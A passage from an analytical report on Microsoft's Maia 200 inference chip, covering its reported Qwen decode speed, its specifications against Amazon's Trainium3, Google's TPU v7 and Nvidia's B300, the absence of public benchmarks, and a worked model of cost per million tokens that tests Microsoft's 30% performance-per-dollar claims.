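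The most likely explanation is a batch of requests whose size Xu and colleagues don't mention. The table shows how much bandwidth the reported speed would take for different batches, if each request has its own cache of 0.94 GB:

| Requests in the batch | Data read per step | Tokens per second, each user | Bandwidth needed | Share of 7 TB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.1 GB | 2,434 | 36.7 TB/s | 524% |
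| 4 | 17.9 GB | 609 | 10.9 TB/s | 156% |
| 8 | 21.7 GB | 304 | 6.6 TB/s | 94% |
| 13 | 26.4 GB | 187 | 4.9 TB/s | 70% |
| 32 | 44.2 GB | 76 | 3.4 TB/s | 48% |

The batch must contain at least eight requests. If the "estimated maximum" assumes the full 7 TB/s, a batch of 12 or 13 would be consistent with both the speed and the 70% figure. A batch of about 30 would be consistent with the bandwidth from the matrix tests. Xu and colleagues write that the model processes one token at a time, but this could mean one token for each request in a batch.

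Other explanations fit less well:

- A narrower number format isn't enough. With all weights and caches in MXFP4, the limit for one request would still be about 1,750 tokens per second.
- Splitting the model across the four chips of a tray would raise the BF16 limit to 1,857. Eight chips would raise it to 3,713, but the text mentions only one chip, and 2,434 would be 66% of that limit, not more than 70%.
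- With a misplaced decimal point, the true figure would be 243.4 tokens per second. This is 52% of the single-request limit, remarkably close to the bandwidth in the matrix tests, but it doesn't match the 70% either.

Readers can't reconstruct the estimated maximum. Xu and colleagues write that their table of Qwen's matrices shows the expected bandwidth for each, but the printed table has only shapes, counts and sizes. ServeTheHome's report of the Hot Chips talk doesn't mention the Qwen test. As of early December 2026, Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a correction or fuller account.

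The matrix tests give a more cautious estimate for a single user. About 88% of Qwen's weights are in matrices larger than 119 MB, the size at which the chip passed half of its peak bandwidth. At 51.4% of 7 TB/s, one request would get about 240 tokens per second, or one every 4 milliseconds. That is much faster than Microsoft's targets require, as expected for a model this small.

### What Microsoft has not published

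Xu and colleagues call the Qwen run a "first feasibility study" and say that they didn't intend a full set of benchmarks. Several results that would bear directly on Microsoft's claims are missing:

- FP4 speed. There is no published measurement behind the 10 petaFLOPS in the announcement. If FP4 reaches 96% of its peak, as FP8 does, the chip would manage about 9 petaFLOPS at 2 GHz, but this is a guess.
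- Large models. Qwen's weights fill 7% of one chip's HBM. The model has no experts and needs no network, so the test leaves out most of what makes a trillion-weight model hard to serve.
- Response times under load. The 20 to 30 milliseconds per token are targets, and Microsoft hasn't shown how many users a chip can serve while meeting them. Dighe and Levin themselves write that an "efficient frontier", which is a curve, increasingly defines inference. The only complete-model result is a single point with an unknown batch size.
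- Power. Xu and colleagues ran the matrix tests "unthrottled", meaning that the chip didn't lower its clock, but they give no wattage. Nobody outside Microsoft can tell whether the chip held 2 GHz within its TDP of 750 watts.
- A rival chip on the same test. Xu and colleagues write that Maia outperforms "comparable GPUs and CPUs" in matrix multiplication, but they don't name the chips or give their results.

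Microsoft evidently has more data than this. According to Peddie, when Microsoft presented Maia 300 in October 2026, it said a full Maia 300 rack would produce up to seven times as many tokens as a Maia 200 rack. Microsoft must have measured or modeled the Maia 200 rack's output to make that comparison, but the claim gives only the ratio.

The ratio can't be converted into tokens per second. The new rack has twice as many chips, so each chip would be about 3.5 times as fast, while its memory bandwidth is about 2.6 times as high. More compute, narrower storage formats, larger batches and better use of the bandwidth could all contribute to the remaining factor of 1.4. The matrix tests suggest that Maia 200 needs to use its bandwidth better. InfoQ reports that practitioners questioned Microsoft's claim about the new chip's tokens per watt.

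### Independent tests

As of early December 2026, Maia 200 has no known results in standard public benchmarks or in independent tests by universities or reviewers. Microsoft designed the chip for its own data centers, so a reviewer can't simply buy one to test.

The best-known standard is MLPerf Inference, which the industry group MLCommons runs. *MLPerf Inference Benchmark* (2019), the paper that introduced it, argues that data centers should be judged on "latency-bounded throughput", the amount of work a system completes while still answering within a time limit. The benchmark's rules also set a minimum accuracy for each model, so a company can't raise its score by rounding the weights so coarsely that accuracy falls below that minimum, which would be tempting with a 4-bit chip.

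The benchmark has separate scenarios because a chip can do well in one and badly in another. In the offline scenario all the requests are available at the start, and in the server scenario they arrive over time. Newer rounds add an interactive scenario for users who expect fast replies. NVIDIA (2026) lists these results for the large model DeepSeek-R1 from the April 2026 round, version 6.0:

| Scenario | Tokens per second |
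|---|---|
| Offline | 2,494,310 |
| Server | 1,555,110 |
| Interactive | 250,634 |

The figures come from several entries, so differences in system size may explain part of the tenfold drop. Still, a speed in tokens per second is hard to interpret without the test conditions, and Microsoft doesn't give them for its Qwen result.

Kim reports in *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again* that the accelerators in the April round came from AMD, Nvidia and Intel. Rißka's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* describes results from the same three companies in the September round. Google entered an older TPU in a round published in April 2025 but has not submitted its TPU v7, according to Kim. Maia's absence is therefore not a sign of poor performance, since a hyperscaler that uses its chips mainly for its own services has less to gain from a public score than a company that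 sells them.

An MLPerf score would also have limits. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) calls the April results only partially comparable, because the companies chose different models, scenarios and system sizes. Scores also go out of date quickly. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reports that software changes alone made Nvidia's systems up to 1.6 times as fast between April and September. Maia's software is younger and may have at least as much room to improve, so the August measurements are probably not the best the chip can do.

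Signal65's analyst paper *Azure Maia 200 and the New Era of Hyperscaler Inference Silicon* (February 2026) relays Microsoft's own statements about the design, though it could be mistaken for an outside test.

Microsoft publishes standard benchmarks for other hardware in its data centers. *Azure VMs deliver inference performance in line with industry benchmarks*, posted on 13 November 2026, reports that Microsoft's engineers tested virtual machines with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips and found the results in line with the published reference from InferenceX, a public benchmark formerly called InferenceMAX. Running the same benchmark on Maia 200 would take some work to adapt the models, but Microsoft already has a team that knows the procedure.

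## How the specifications compare with Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips

Guthrie's claims about Amazon's and Google's chips were claims about peak speed, so the makers' specification sheets are the right evidence for testing them.

| | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (teraFLOPS) | 10,145 | 2,517 | Not listed | 15,000 |
| FP8 (teraFLOPS) | 5,072 | 2,517 | 4,614 | 5,000 |
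| BF16 (teraFLOPS) | 1,268 | 671 | 2,307 | 2,500 |
| HBM capacity | 216 GB | 144 GB | 192 GB | 288 GB |
| HBM bandwidth | 7 TB/s | 4.9 TB/s | 7.4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Chip power | 750 W | Not listed | Not listed | Up to 1,400 W |
| Chips per network domain | 6,144 | 144 | 9,216 | 72 |

Amazon's figures come from AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* and server documentation, Google's from Google Cloud, and Nvidia's B300 figures from its developer blog and product page. Amazon and Google give memory capacity in GB in some places and in GiB, a slightly larger unit, in others. The table uses GB throughout.

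All the arithmetic rates are "dense", meaning that the chip carries out every multiplication. Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if a model's developers have set a fixed share of its weights to zero, and manufacturers quote a higher "sparse" rate for these chips. AWS lists 2,517 teraFLOPS for sparse BF16 on Trainium3, almost four times the dense rate. Comparing that figure with Maia 200's dense rate would make Trainium3 seem twice as fast in BF16, when it is about half as fast.

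The B300's BF16 rate has to be converted for the same reason. Nvidia lists 360 petaFLOPS for a rack of 72 GPUs, or 5 per GPU, but this is the sparse rate, and the dense rate is half that. Nvidia sells two versions of the B300. The table lists the faster one, which is used in GB300 racks. The version for eight-GPU servers is about 10% slower and uses up to 1,200 watts.

### The claim about Trainium3

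Guthrie said that Maia 200 has three times the FP4 performance of Amazon's Trainium3. Microsoft understated its lead, because the ratio is four by the manufacturers' own figures (10,145 teraflops against 2,517). Signal65 also gives the ratio as four. Microsoft hasn't explained the difference, but Maia 200's peak is 303% higher than Trainium3's, so someone may have shortened "three times higher" to "three times".

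Trainium3 was a fair choice for comparison, since Amazon had made it generally available on 2 December 2025, eight weeks before the Maia announcement (AWS, *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training*, 2025).

Maia 200's rated speed is 4.0 times Trainium3's in FP4, 2.0 times in FP8 and 1.9 times in BF16. The lead is largest in FP4 because Maia 200 multiplies FP4 numbers twice as fast as FP8 ones, whereas Trainium3 accepts FP4 numbers but multiplies them no faster than FP8 ones.

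For many models, the FP8 ratio is the better guide. Maia 200 probably runs at its FP8 rate when a model combines FP4 weights with FP8 activations. Trainium3 supports the same combination, which AWS says doubles the effective rate at which the chip loads weights. Amazon's customers therefore get the memory savings of 4-bit weights but no extra arithmetic speed.

### The claim about TPU v7

Guthrie made a more modest claim about Google, that Maia 200's FP8 performance is above TPU v7's. It is 10% higher according to the specifications, but at the 2 GHz clock speed of Microsoft's published tests, Maia 200's FP8 peak falls to 4,719 teraFLOPS, only 2% above Google's figure.

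In BF16 the order reverses, and TPU v7 is 1.8 times as fast as Maia 200. Microsoft designed its chip mainly for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers. The chip analysis site xpu.pub infers that Google started from the 16-bit multipliers of earlier TPUs and fitted two FP8 multiply-adds onto each, which would explain why TPU v7 runs FP8 at exactly twice its BF16 rate.

Google Cloud lists no FP4 rate for TPU v7. Signal65's comparison table gives an FP4 rate of 4,614 teraFLOPS, the same as for FP8, presumably because the chip would have to convert FP4 numbers to FP8 before multiplying them. If that rate is right, Maia 200 is 2.2 times as fast in FP4.

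Guthrie's broader claim that Maia 200 was the most performant in-house chip of any hyperscaler was thus correct in January 2026 for FP4 and FP8 arithmetic and for memory capacity. However, Google's TPU v7 had faster BF16 arithmetic, higher memory bandwidth and a larger network domain.

### When memory sets the pace

Most of decode is limited by memory bandwidth, and there the differences are much smaller. Maia 200's bandwidth is 1.4 times that of Trainium3 and 5% below that of TPU v7. The 70-billion-weight model in FP8 from the first section shows what this means in practice. The next table gives upper limits for one chip of each kind, calculated from the specifications:

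| | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic for a 10,000-token prompt | 0.28 s | 0.56 s | 0.30 s | 0.28 s |
| Decode for one user (tokens per second) | 100 | 70 | 105 | 114 |
| Requests served at once within 30 ms per token | 140 | 74 | 122 | 170 |
| Decode for the whole chip (tokens per second) | 4,700 | 2,500 | 4,700 | 5,700 |

The last two rows assume 1 GB of KV cache per request. They show Maia 200 ahead of Trainium3 by a factor of 1.9, rather than the 1.4 that bandwidth alone would give. Trainium3 has 144 GB of HBM, and the model's weights take up 70 GB, which leaves room for only 74 caches. Maia 200 has room for almost twice as many, so each read of the weights serves more requests.

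Amazon's customers can recover much of this by splitting the model. With half the weights on each of two Trainium3 chips, the limit rises from 2,500 to 3,700 tokens per second per chip. Maia 200 gains less from splitting, so its lead falls to about 1.6 times. With more chips, the lead approaches the bandwidth ratio of 1.4, ignoring the time each system loses to communication.

Google's chip has less memory than Maia 200 but reads it slightly faster, and the two effects cancel out. Based on specifications alone, an operator running this model would have no reason to pay more for either chip's decode performance.

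Extra peak arithmetic is also harder to use when bandwidth doesn't keep up. In FP8, Maia 200 needs about 725 operations per byte before arithmetic becomes the limit, compared with 625 for TPU v7 and the B300, and 514 for Trainium3. The batch of 140 requests performs only about 93 operations per byte, so all four chips would spend most of each decode step waiting for memory.

These calculations assume that every chip uses its full bandwidth. In Microsoft's best memory-bound FP8 result, Maia 200 used 56% of its bandwidth, or 3.9 TB/s. Trainium3 would match that speed by using 80% of its bandwidth. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, SemiAnalysis, 2026) describes Trainium3's utilization of both arithmetic and bandwidth as high. Maia 200's lead in decode could therefore be smaller than 1.4 times, at least for work that resembles Microsoft's matrix tests.

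Maia 200 and Trainium3 also have similar amounts of on-chip memory. Signal65 treats Maia 200's 272 MB of SRAM as one of its distinguishing features and leaves Trainium3's figure blank in its table, but AWS lists 256 MiB (268 MB) for Trainium3's main on-chip buffer.

### Nvidia's B300

One B300 is stronger than one Maia 200 in most respects, with 1.5 times the FP4 speed, twice the BF16 speed, a third more memory and 14% more bandwidth. Maia 200 is about 1% faster in FP8.

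Nvidia has also sped up the calculation of exponentials, which appears to be a weakness of Maia 200. Softmax, a step in attention, needs an exponential for every score. Nvidia says the B300 can calculate 10.7 trillion exponentials per second, about twice as many as the original Blackwell GPU. With 128 numbers per head, the B300's FP8 circuits could produce at most 9.8 trillion scores per second, so the two rates are now well matched. By the same calculation, Maia 200 handled about 3.2 trillion scores per second in Microsoft's best attention test. Because this compares Maia 200's measured rate with the B300's peak, the real gap is probably smaller.

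Maia 200 does better once power is included:

| Per watt of chip power | Maia 200 (750 W) | B300 (1,400 W) | Maia 200's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 (teraFLOPS) | 13.5 | 10.7 | 26% |
| FP8 (teraFLOPS) | 6.8 | 3.6 | 89% |
| BF16 (teraFLOPS) | 1.7 | 1.8 | −5% |
| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 9.3 | 5.7 | 63% |

Memory bandwidth matters most for decode. Two Maia 200 chips would use slightly more power than one B300, but they could read from memory at 14 TB/s instead of 8 TB/s and would have 432 GB of memory instead of 288 GB.

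Some of this advantage comes from newer manufacturing. TSMC makes Maia 200 in its 3-nanometer process and the B300 in 4NP, an older one. The B300 has two dies, each close to the maximum size, with 208 billion transistors in total. Per die, Maia 200 has twice the B300's FP8 speed. The original Blackwell GPU is closer to Maia 200 in performance, with 10 petaFLOPS in FP4, 5 in FP8 and 8 TB/s of bandwidth, but it uses up to 1,200 watts.

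The power figures may not cover exactly the same parts, because Microsoft gives a thermal design power for the system on chip (SoC) and Nvidia gives a maximum for the GPU. The launch-day table that heise online reproduced has a higher estimate of 880 watts for Maia 200. At that wattage, Maia 200 would still deliver 8% more FP4 performance per watt than the B300 and about 60% more FP8 performance per watt.

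Microsoft's comparison table covered only Maia 200, Trainium3 and TPU v7. Guthrie gave no reason for leaving out Nvidia, though he limited the claim to chips that hyperscalers design for themselves. The limit makes commercial sense, because Microsoft competes with Amazon and Google for cloud customers but buys Nvidia's GPUs and rents them out. It also helped Maia 200 look better, because its FP4 rate, the table's most prominent number, would have ranked second rather than first if the table had included Nvidia's B300.

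Xu and colleagues at Microsoft wrote in their August paper that they avoided direct comparisons in order to show the architecture's efficiency. That explains the paper's focus, but not why Microsoft chose the columns it did for the table in its product announcement. The claim of 30% better performance per dollar is probably an indirect comparison with Nvidia, since Microsoft's fleet contains many Nvidia GPUs.

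### Chip power and system power

An accelerator needs a host processor, network equipment, cooling and power supplies, all of which use electricity. For the eight-GPU version of the B300, SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B300* lists 1,200 watts per chip but 1,900 watts "all-in", so the rest of the system uses about 58% as much power as the GPU itself.

The comparison with Nvidia depends heavily on how much power Maia 200's supporting equipment uses, which Microsoft has not published. If that equipment uses 700 watts per chip, as it does for this B300, the total is 1,450 watts per Maia 200. Maia 200 then loses its FP4 advantage per watt, with 7.0 teraFLOPS per watt against the B300's 7.1, and its FP8 advantage shrinks from 80% to 48%. If the equipment's power use instead grows in proportion to chip power, Maia 200 keeps its full advantage per watt over this B300, 20% in FP4 and 80% in FP8.

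The truth probably lies in between. Maia 200's network controllers are on the die, so the 750 watts should already include them, whereas Nvidia's separate network cards use power in addition to the GPU's. The direct links within a tray also reduce the number of switches needed. On the other hand, Microsoft can install Maia 200 in older, air-cooled data centers by adding a heat exchanger to the rack, whose fans and pumps also use power.

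Xu and colleagues give one figure for comparison, a 15% energy saving over any other accelerator in Microsoft's fleet, according to internal data. That means about 18% more work per unit of energy, which is close to the FP4 advantage in chip power and far below the FP8 one. Microsoft doesn't identify the workload or the closest competitor, so the similarity to the FP4 figure could be a coincidence, but the claim is hard to reconcile with an energy advantage near 89%.

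xpu.pub estimates that each TPU v7 uses about 1 kilowatt, based on dividing the nearly 10 megawatts of a full system by its 9,216 chips. This figure includes the power of at least some of the equipment around the chips, so it would be unfair to Google to compare it with Maia 200's 750 watts. It should be compared with the B300's 1,900 watts.

### How analysts read the comparison

Signal65 wrote in a February 2026 paper that Maia 200's FP4 speed clearly sets it apart from the other hyperscalers' chips. It also called peak specifications "directional indicators" and listed what outside customers would still need to know, including sustained speed on popular models, advice on converting models to FP4 and FP8, and the total cost per token.

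The paper's cover has the words "Sponsored by", but the text never names the sponsor. It is most likely Microsoft, since the paper is about its product and relies on its statements. Signal65 also discloses that it does work for companies mentioned in the paper. The rates listed in the paper's comparison table are accurate, but some of the blank cells favor Microsoft. For example, the table lists Maia 200's maximum network domain as 6,144 chips but has no entry for Google's TPU v7, although Google's figure is 9,216.

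SemiAnalysis has since tested some of Maia 200's competitors with its InferenceX benchmark, and the results are a reason not to rank chips by specifications. Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 and Google's TPUs matched or beat Nvidia's GB300 systems on the cost of generating tokens, even though Trainium3 has the lowest figures in nearly every row of the table, with half the B300's FP8 speed and 61% of its bandwidth. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) write in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon "has finally proven itself".

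Chen and colleagues attribute the result partly to Amazon's low supply costs and partly to the design of the chip, which they say was built for AI from the start. Microsoft makes much the same argument for Maia 200, so the result is mildly encouraging for its approach. But Maia 200 has no known results in the benchmark, so this result doesn't show that it would do equally well.

The number format also affects these comparisons. *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) reports that TPU v7 delivered up to 50% better performance per dollar than Nvidia's B200 and B300 on a Qwen model with 397 billion weights. Every chip ran the model in FP8. The B300 computes three times as fast in FP4, so using FP8 left much of its speed unused, as it would with Maia 200.

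### Newer chips by December 2026

On 1 December 2026 Amazon made two kinds of servers with Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips, available in its cloud (Haranas, 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*). Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said that the larger kind delivers 2.5 times the inference performance of Amazon's GB300 servers. This is a seller's comparison of complete systems, but even a much smaller gain would put Rubin well ahead of Maia 200 per chip.

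Amazon's newest product, Trainium3SR, is aimed at decode. It pairs Trainium3, which handles prefill, with a new chip that keeps its data in SRAM and generates the answer. It was in limited preview in early December, according to *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026). Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on Trainium3SR.

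Maia 200 would struggle to match the higher speed. Xie and colleagues report that Ergo uses 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights for each token. At one byte per weight and one token per pass, 2,200 tokens per second would require 121 TB/s, the full bandwidth of 17 Maia 200 chips. Those chips would have 0.45 milliseconds for each token, and by the estimate in the previous section, exchanges between two trays would take 0.29 milliseconds even for the small Qwen model. Drafting several tokens at once would ease both limits, but Microsoft designed Maia 200 for large batches and 20 to 30 milliseconds per token.

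Amazon expects the first Trainium4 servers to be in production in the second half of 2027. It is targeting ten times Trainium3's FP4 speed, five times its bandwidth and twice its memory, or about 25 petaFLOPS, 24.5 TB/s and 288 GB per chip. That would be 2.5 times Maia 200's FP4 speed and 3.5 times its bandwidth. According to a Chinese news report, 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), up to 1,152 chips will form one network domain, and Amazon's targets a year earlier were six times the compute and four times the bandwidth.

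Google has described its eighth-generation TPUs, but Google Cloud's undated documentation lists TPU v7 as the latest available to customers. Guthrie's claim applied only to the seventh generation.

AMD, the other large seller of GPUs, launched its MI400 series in July 2026, according to AIMultiple. OpenAI, Oracle and Meta had agreed to take chips from the series starting in the second half of the year. These agreements aren't evidence that AMD has delivered on schedule.

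Ten months after its announcement, Maia 200 is still faster on paper than Trainium3 and roughly level with TPU v7, the two chips Microsoft chose for comparison. A single Maia 200 no longer competes with a chip from Nvidia's newest generation, and Microsoft has already presented its successor, Maia 300. Maia 200's strongest remaining specification is its memory bandwidth and FP8 throughput at 750 watts, which matters to a company with limited electricity for its data centers.

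## What is known about cost per token

Microsoft has promoted Maia 200 mainly on cost. Guthrie's launch post for Microsoft says the chip gives "30% better performance per dollar than the latest generation hardware in our fleet". DataCenterNews' *Microsoft unveils Maia 200 AI chip to cut token costs* (2026) pointed out the same day that Microsoft didn't name that hardware. The post also doesn't say which model and response speed the comparison used, or which costs Microsoft counted.

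Microsoft has since varied the wording of the claim. Its press page and a post by chief executive Satya Nadella, reproduced in The Tech Outlook's *Microsoft introduces its latest AI inference accelerator, Maia 200, in Azure* (2026), use vaguer baselines. Nadella repeated the claim on Microsoft's January, April and July 2026 earnings calls. The August paper by Microsoft engineers makes the strongest version of the claim.

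| Date in 2026 | Where | Claimed gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 January | Launch post | 30% better performance per dollar | Latest generation of hardware in the fleet |
| 26 January | Press page | 30% better performance per dollar | "Existing systems" |
| 26 January | Nadella's post | 30% better performance per dollar | "Current systems" |
| 28 January | Earnings call | Over 30% improved total cost of ownership | Latest generation of hardware in the fleet |
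| 29 April | Earnings call | Over 30% improved tokens per dollar | Latest silicon in the fleet |
| 29 July | Earnings call | 30% better performance per dollar | Latest generation of hardware in the fleet |
| August | Engineers' paper | 30% lower total cost of ownership, 15% less energy | Any other AI accelerator in the fleet |

Total cost of ownership (TCO) is the cost of buying and running a system over its whole life. The table mixes two claims, 30% better performance per dollar and 30% lower cost. If a job costs $100 on the older hardware, 30% better performance per dollar reduces its cost on Maia 200 to $100 ÷ 1.3 = $77, a saving of 23%. A 30% lower cost reduces it to $70, which means each dollar buys 43% more work. A difference of $7 per $100 is large for a company that spends billions on inference.

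Someone may have treated the two as the same. The January phrase "improved TCO" could mean either. Xu and colleagues introduce their version with "internal data suggests" and publish no measurements to support it, so 23% is the cautious reading.

The unnamed hardware is probably Nvidia's GB300, the rack system built around the B300. According to a summary of the *Microsoft Corporation Q1 FY2026 Earnings Call*, Microsoft had deployed the first large GB300 cluster by October 2025. In July, Nadella still spoke of deploying Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, in the future. But Microsoft's fleet also includes AMD chips, and the company hasn't confirmed which product it used.

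### Did Microsoft claim to be cheaper than Amazon and Google?

ITPro's article on the chip is headlined "Microsoft unveils Maia 200 accelerator, claiming better performance per dollar than Amazon and Google", but it includes no statement from Microsoft to support the claim about Amazon and Google. Its comparisons with Amazon's Trainium3 and Google's TPU v7 are about speed.

Other outlets, including SiliconANGLE (2026), wrongly described the 30% as a gain over Maia 100. CRN Asia's *Microsoft takes on AWS, Google and Nvidia with Maia 200* made the same mistake, though it correctly noted that Microsoft gave no cost comparison with competitors. A 30% gain over a chip from 2023 would be a poor result, since Maia 200 has almost four times Maia 100's memory bandwidth.

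Microsoft executive Guthrie went further than the launch post, saying in a promotional video that Maia was "30 percent cheaper than any other AI silicon on the market today", according to Briefly's *Microsoft looks to drive down AI infra costs with Maia 200*, an extract from an article in The Register. Taken literally, that claim covers Amazon's and Google's chips, though Guthrie didn't name them.

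Microsoft has published nothing to support that broader claim. On the January call, Nadella said the accelerators in Microsoft's fleet were Nvidia's, AMD's and its own, so cost data from that fleet can't show whether Maia 200 is cheaper than Trainium3 or TPU v7. Being cheaper than the GB300 wouldn't show it either, because SemiAnalysis found that Trainium3 and TPU v7 both matched or beat GB300 systems on cost.

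Dighe and Levin claim that Maia 200 is among the accelerators with the highest FP4 performance per dollar in any cloud. The claim concerns peak arithmetic, which has little effect on the cost of decode.

### How to calculate the cost of a million tokens

The calculation divides what a system costs per hour by what it produces per hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost ÷ millions of tokens served per hour

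hourly cost = (accelerator and server + network) ÷ hours of service life + electricity + building + staff and repairs

tokens served per hour = tokens per second at full load × 3,600 × utilization

Utilization here means a chip's average output over its life as a share of its full-load output. A chip that is idle half the time for lack of requests has a utilization of 50%, but its purchase price stays the same.

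The following example is for one GPU in a large system. The dollar amounts are illustrative and not Microsoft's prices. The service lives come from Microsoft's January call, on which chief financial officer Amy Hood said that servers depreciate over six years and that buildings and similar assets should earn money for 15 years or more. The power draw of 2 kilowatts is close to the 1.9 kilowatts per GPU that SemiAnalysis lists for an eight-GPU B300 server.

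| Item | Assumption | Cost per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU and its share of the server | $40,000 over six years | $0.76 | 55% |
| Network | $10,000 over six years | $0.19 | 14% |
| Electricity | 2 kW at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour | $0.16 | 11% |
| Building, power supply and cooling | $24,000 over 15 years | $0.18 | 13% |
| Staff and repairs | Fixed amount | $0.10 | 7% |
| Total | | $1.39 | 100% |

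For output, SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes a configuration in which each GPU produces about 5,900 tokens per second while each user receives about 25. At an assumed utilization of 60%, that comes to 12.7 million tokens per hour, and a million tokens cost about 11 cents. The next table changes one assumption at a time:

| Change | Cost per million tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|
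| None | $0.109 | |
| Utilization of 30% instead of 60% | $0.219 | +100% |
| Utilization of 90% instead of 60% | $0.073 | −33% |
| GPU and server at half the price | $0.080 | −27% |
| Equipment lasts four years instead of six | $0.147 | +34% |
| Electricity at half the price | $0.103 | −6% |

Halving the price of electricity saves less than a quarter as much as halving the price of the GPU and server. The example understates the importance of the purchase price because it ignores the cost of capital. If Microsoft wanted a 10% annual return on the money it spends on equipment, the GPU, server and network would cost $1.31 per hour instead of $0.95.

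Response speed affects cost per token more than anything in the table. In the same SemiAnalysis configuration, when each user receives 260 tokens per second, output falls to about 200 tokens per second per GPU, and the cost rises about 30-fold to $3.23 per million tokens. A company can therefore report very different costs for the same chip depending on the response speed it promises.

The example also helps to interpret the August paper. Using 15% less energy would cut the total cost by only 1.7% through the electricity bill, or by 3.7% if the cost of the building also falls in proportion to power. Nearly all of Maia 200's claimed advantage must therefore come from cheaper hardware, more tokens per chip, or both. The equipment cost per token would have to fall by about 28% for a total saving of 23%, and by about 39% for a total saving of 30%.

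Those percentages imply a rough target price. The specification-based estimate in the previous section puts decode speed at 4,700 tokens per second for one Maia 200 and 5,700 for one B300, so a Maia chip generates about 82% as many tokens. If the B300 costs $50,000 with its server and network, a Maia 200 would have to cost about $30,000 on the same basis to save 23%, or about $25,000 to save 30%. The estimate assumes that both chips use the same share of their bandwidth, which nobody has tested.

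### Where savings could come from

The most obvious saving is Nvidia's profit. Nvidia reported a gross margin of 75% for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. If $30,000 of the $40,000 in the example goes to Nvidia, that margin leaves it $22,500 after production costs. A buyer who could avoid paying that $22,500 would cut the total cost of a token by 31%.

Microsoft could therefore reach its claimed saving with a chip that is technically no better than Nvidia's. In practice it can't save Nvidia's whole margin. Nvidia's average margin covers all its products, and a customer as large as Microsoft may get a discount. Gross margin also excludes research and development, which Microsoft has to pay for when it designs its own chip.

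Microsoft still pays the profits of other suppliers, such as TSMC and the memory manufacturers, and Nvidia probably gets better terms from them because it buys more. Memory prices have also been rising, and Hood said in July that higher component prices had added to Microsoft's capital spending. Microsoft pays any increase in the price of HBM directly on every Maia 200, whereas Nvidia could absorb part of the increase on its own chips.

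The on-die network controllers, the direct links within a tray and the standard Ethernet switches should also save money. In the example, the network accounts for 14% of the total, so halving its cost would save about 7%.

Dighe and Levin write that Maia 200 follows the same rack, power and mechanical standards as the GPU systems in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, so Microsoft doesn't need special buildings for it. This avoids an extra cost but doesn't make Maia 200 cheaper to house than a GPU that draws the same power.

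Maia 200 is also specialized for inference. In Semi Doped's *An Interview with Microsoft's Saurabh Dighe About Maia 200*, Dighe said the chip would look very different, with a higher TDP, if Microsoft had pursued peak performance or tried to cover training as well. The chip's small BF16 units are one result of this specialization.

Using less power saves little on the electricity bill, but it can be worth much more when a company can't get enough electricity. Nadella said on the January call that Microsoft optimizes for "tokens per watt per dollar", and Hood said that demand exceeded supply. If a data center has a fixed power supply, a chip that does the same work with 15% less energy lets it serve 18% more tokens. Those extra tokens bring in revenue, which a cost calculation leaves out.

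In July, Nadella reported 40% better performance per watt for Microsoft's MAI models on Maia 200, more than twice the 18% implied by the August paper. Microsoft designs the MAI models together with the chip, which could explain a larger gain, but Nadella didn't say what the baseline was.

DeMichillie (2026) writes in *Maia 200 Aims to Lower AI Inference Costs* that custom chips are slower than the fastest Nvidia GPUs but commonly offer much better price-performance. This makes Microsoft's claim plausible but does not confirm the 30% figure.

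### Costs that Microsoft may have left out

Microsoft hasn't disclosed what Maia 200 cost to design or how many chips it has made. Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes ten thousand or a million of them, so the design cost per chip falls as volume rises. In the worked example, a 23% saving is worth about $17,000 over the six-year life of one GPU. If Microsoft spent an illustrative $1 billion on design and prototypes, Maia chips would have to replace about 59,000 GPUs before the savings covered that cost. If each Maia chip produces 82% of a B300's output, replacing that many GPUs would take roughly 72,000 Maia chips, or almost twelve full network domains.

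An investor who wants to know whether the Maia programme has paid off needs to count design spending, but an operator deciding whether to install another rack can ignore it because Microsoft has already spent the money. "Performance per dollar" could reasonably be calculated either way, and including design spending would give a lower number.

The network protocol and much of the software should also carry over to later chips, so attributing all of the development cost to Maia 200 would overstate its cost. But Microsoft presented Maia 300 less than nine months after announcing Maia 200, which may leave Maia 200 little time to build up volume.

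Software is a continuing expense because Microsoft has to write and tune kernels for Maia 200, convert models to the chip's number formats and check the converted models' accuracy, while still doing similar work for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. A team of 300 engineers at $400,000 each, again an illustrative figure, would cost $120 million a year. Spread over 72,000 chips, that is about $1,700 per chip per year, or $10,000 over six years, which would use up most of the saving on each chip.

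Idle time could cost even more. If Maia 200 is 23% cheaper per token than GPUs at the same utilization, and GPUs run at 60%, the advantage disappears once Maia's utilization falls to 46%. GPUs are easier to keep busy because almost any customer can use them. Hood said in January that many of the GPUs Microsoft was buying were already under contract to customers for most of the chips' useful lives. Maia 200 has no such market, and TechInformed (2026) noted at launch that Azure had no public prices, product listings or general availability date for it.

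This risk is small while Microsoft has more demand than capacity, because it can run its own products on Maia chips. The risk would grow if demand weakened, or if new models needed more BF16 arithmetic or more bandwidth between trays than Maia 200 offers. Microsoft might then retire the chips early. In the example, shortening their life from six years to four raises the cost per token by 34%.

### Why Microsoft's accounts don't settle it

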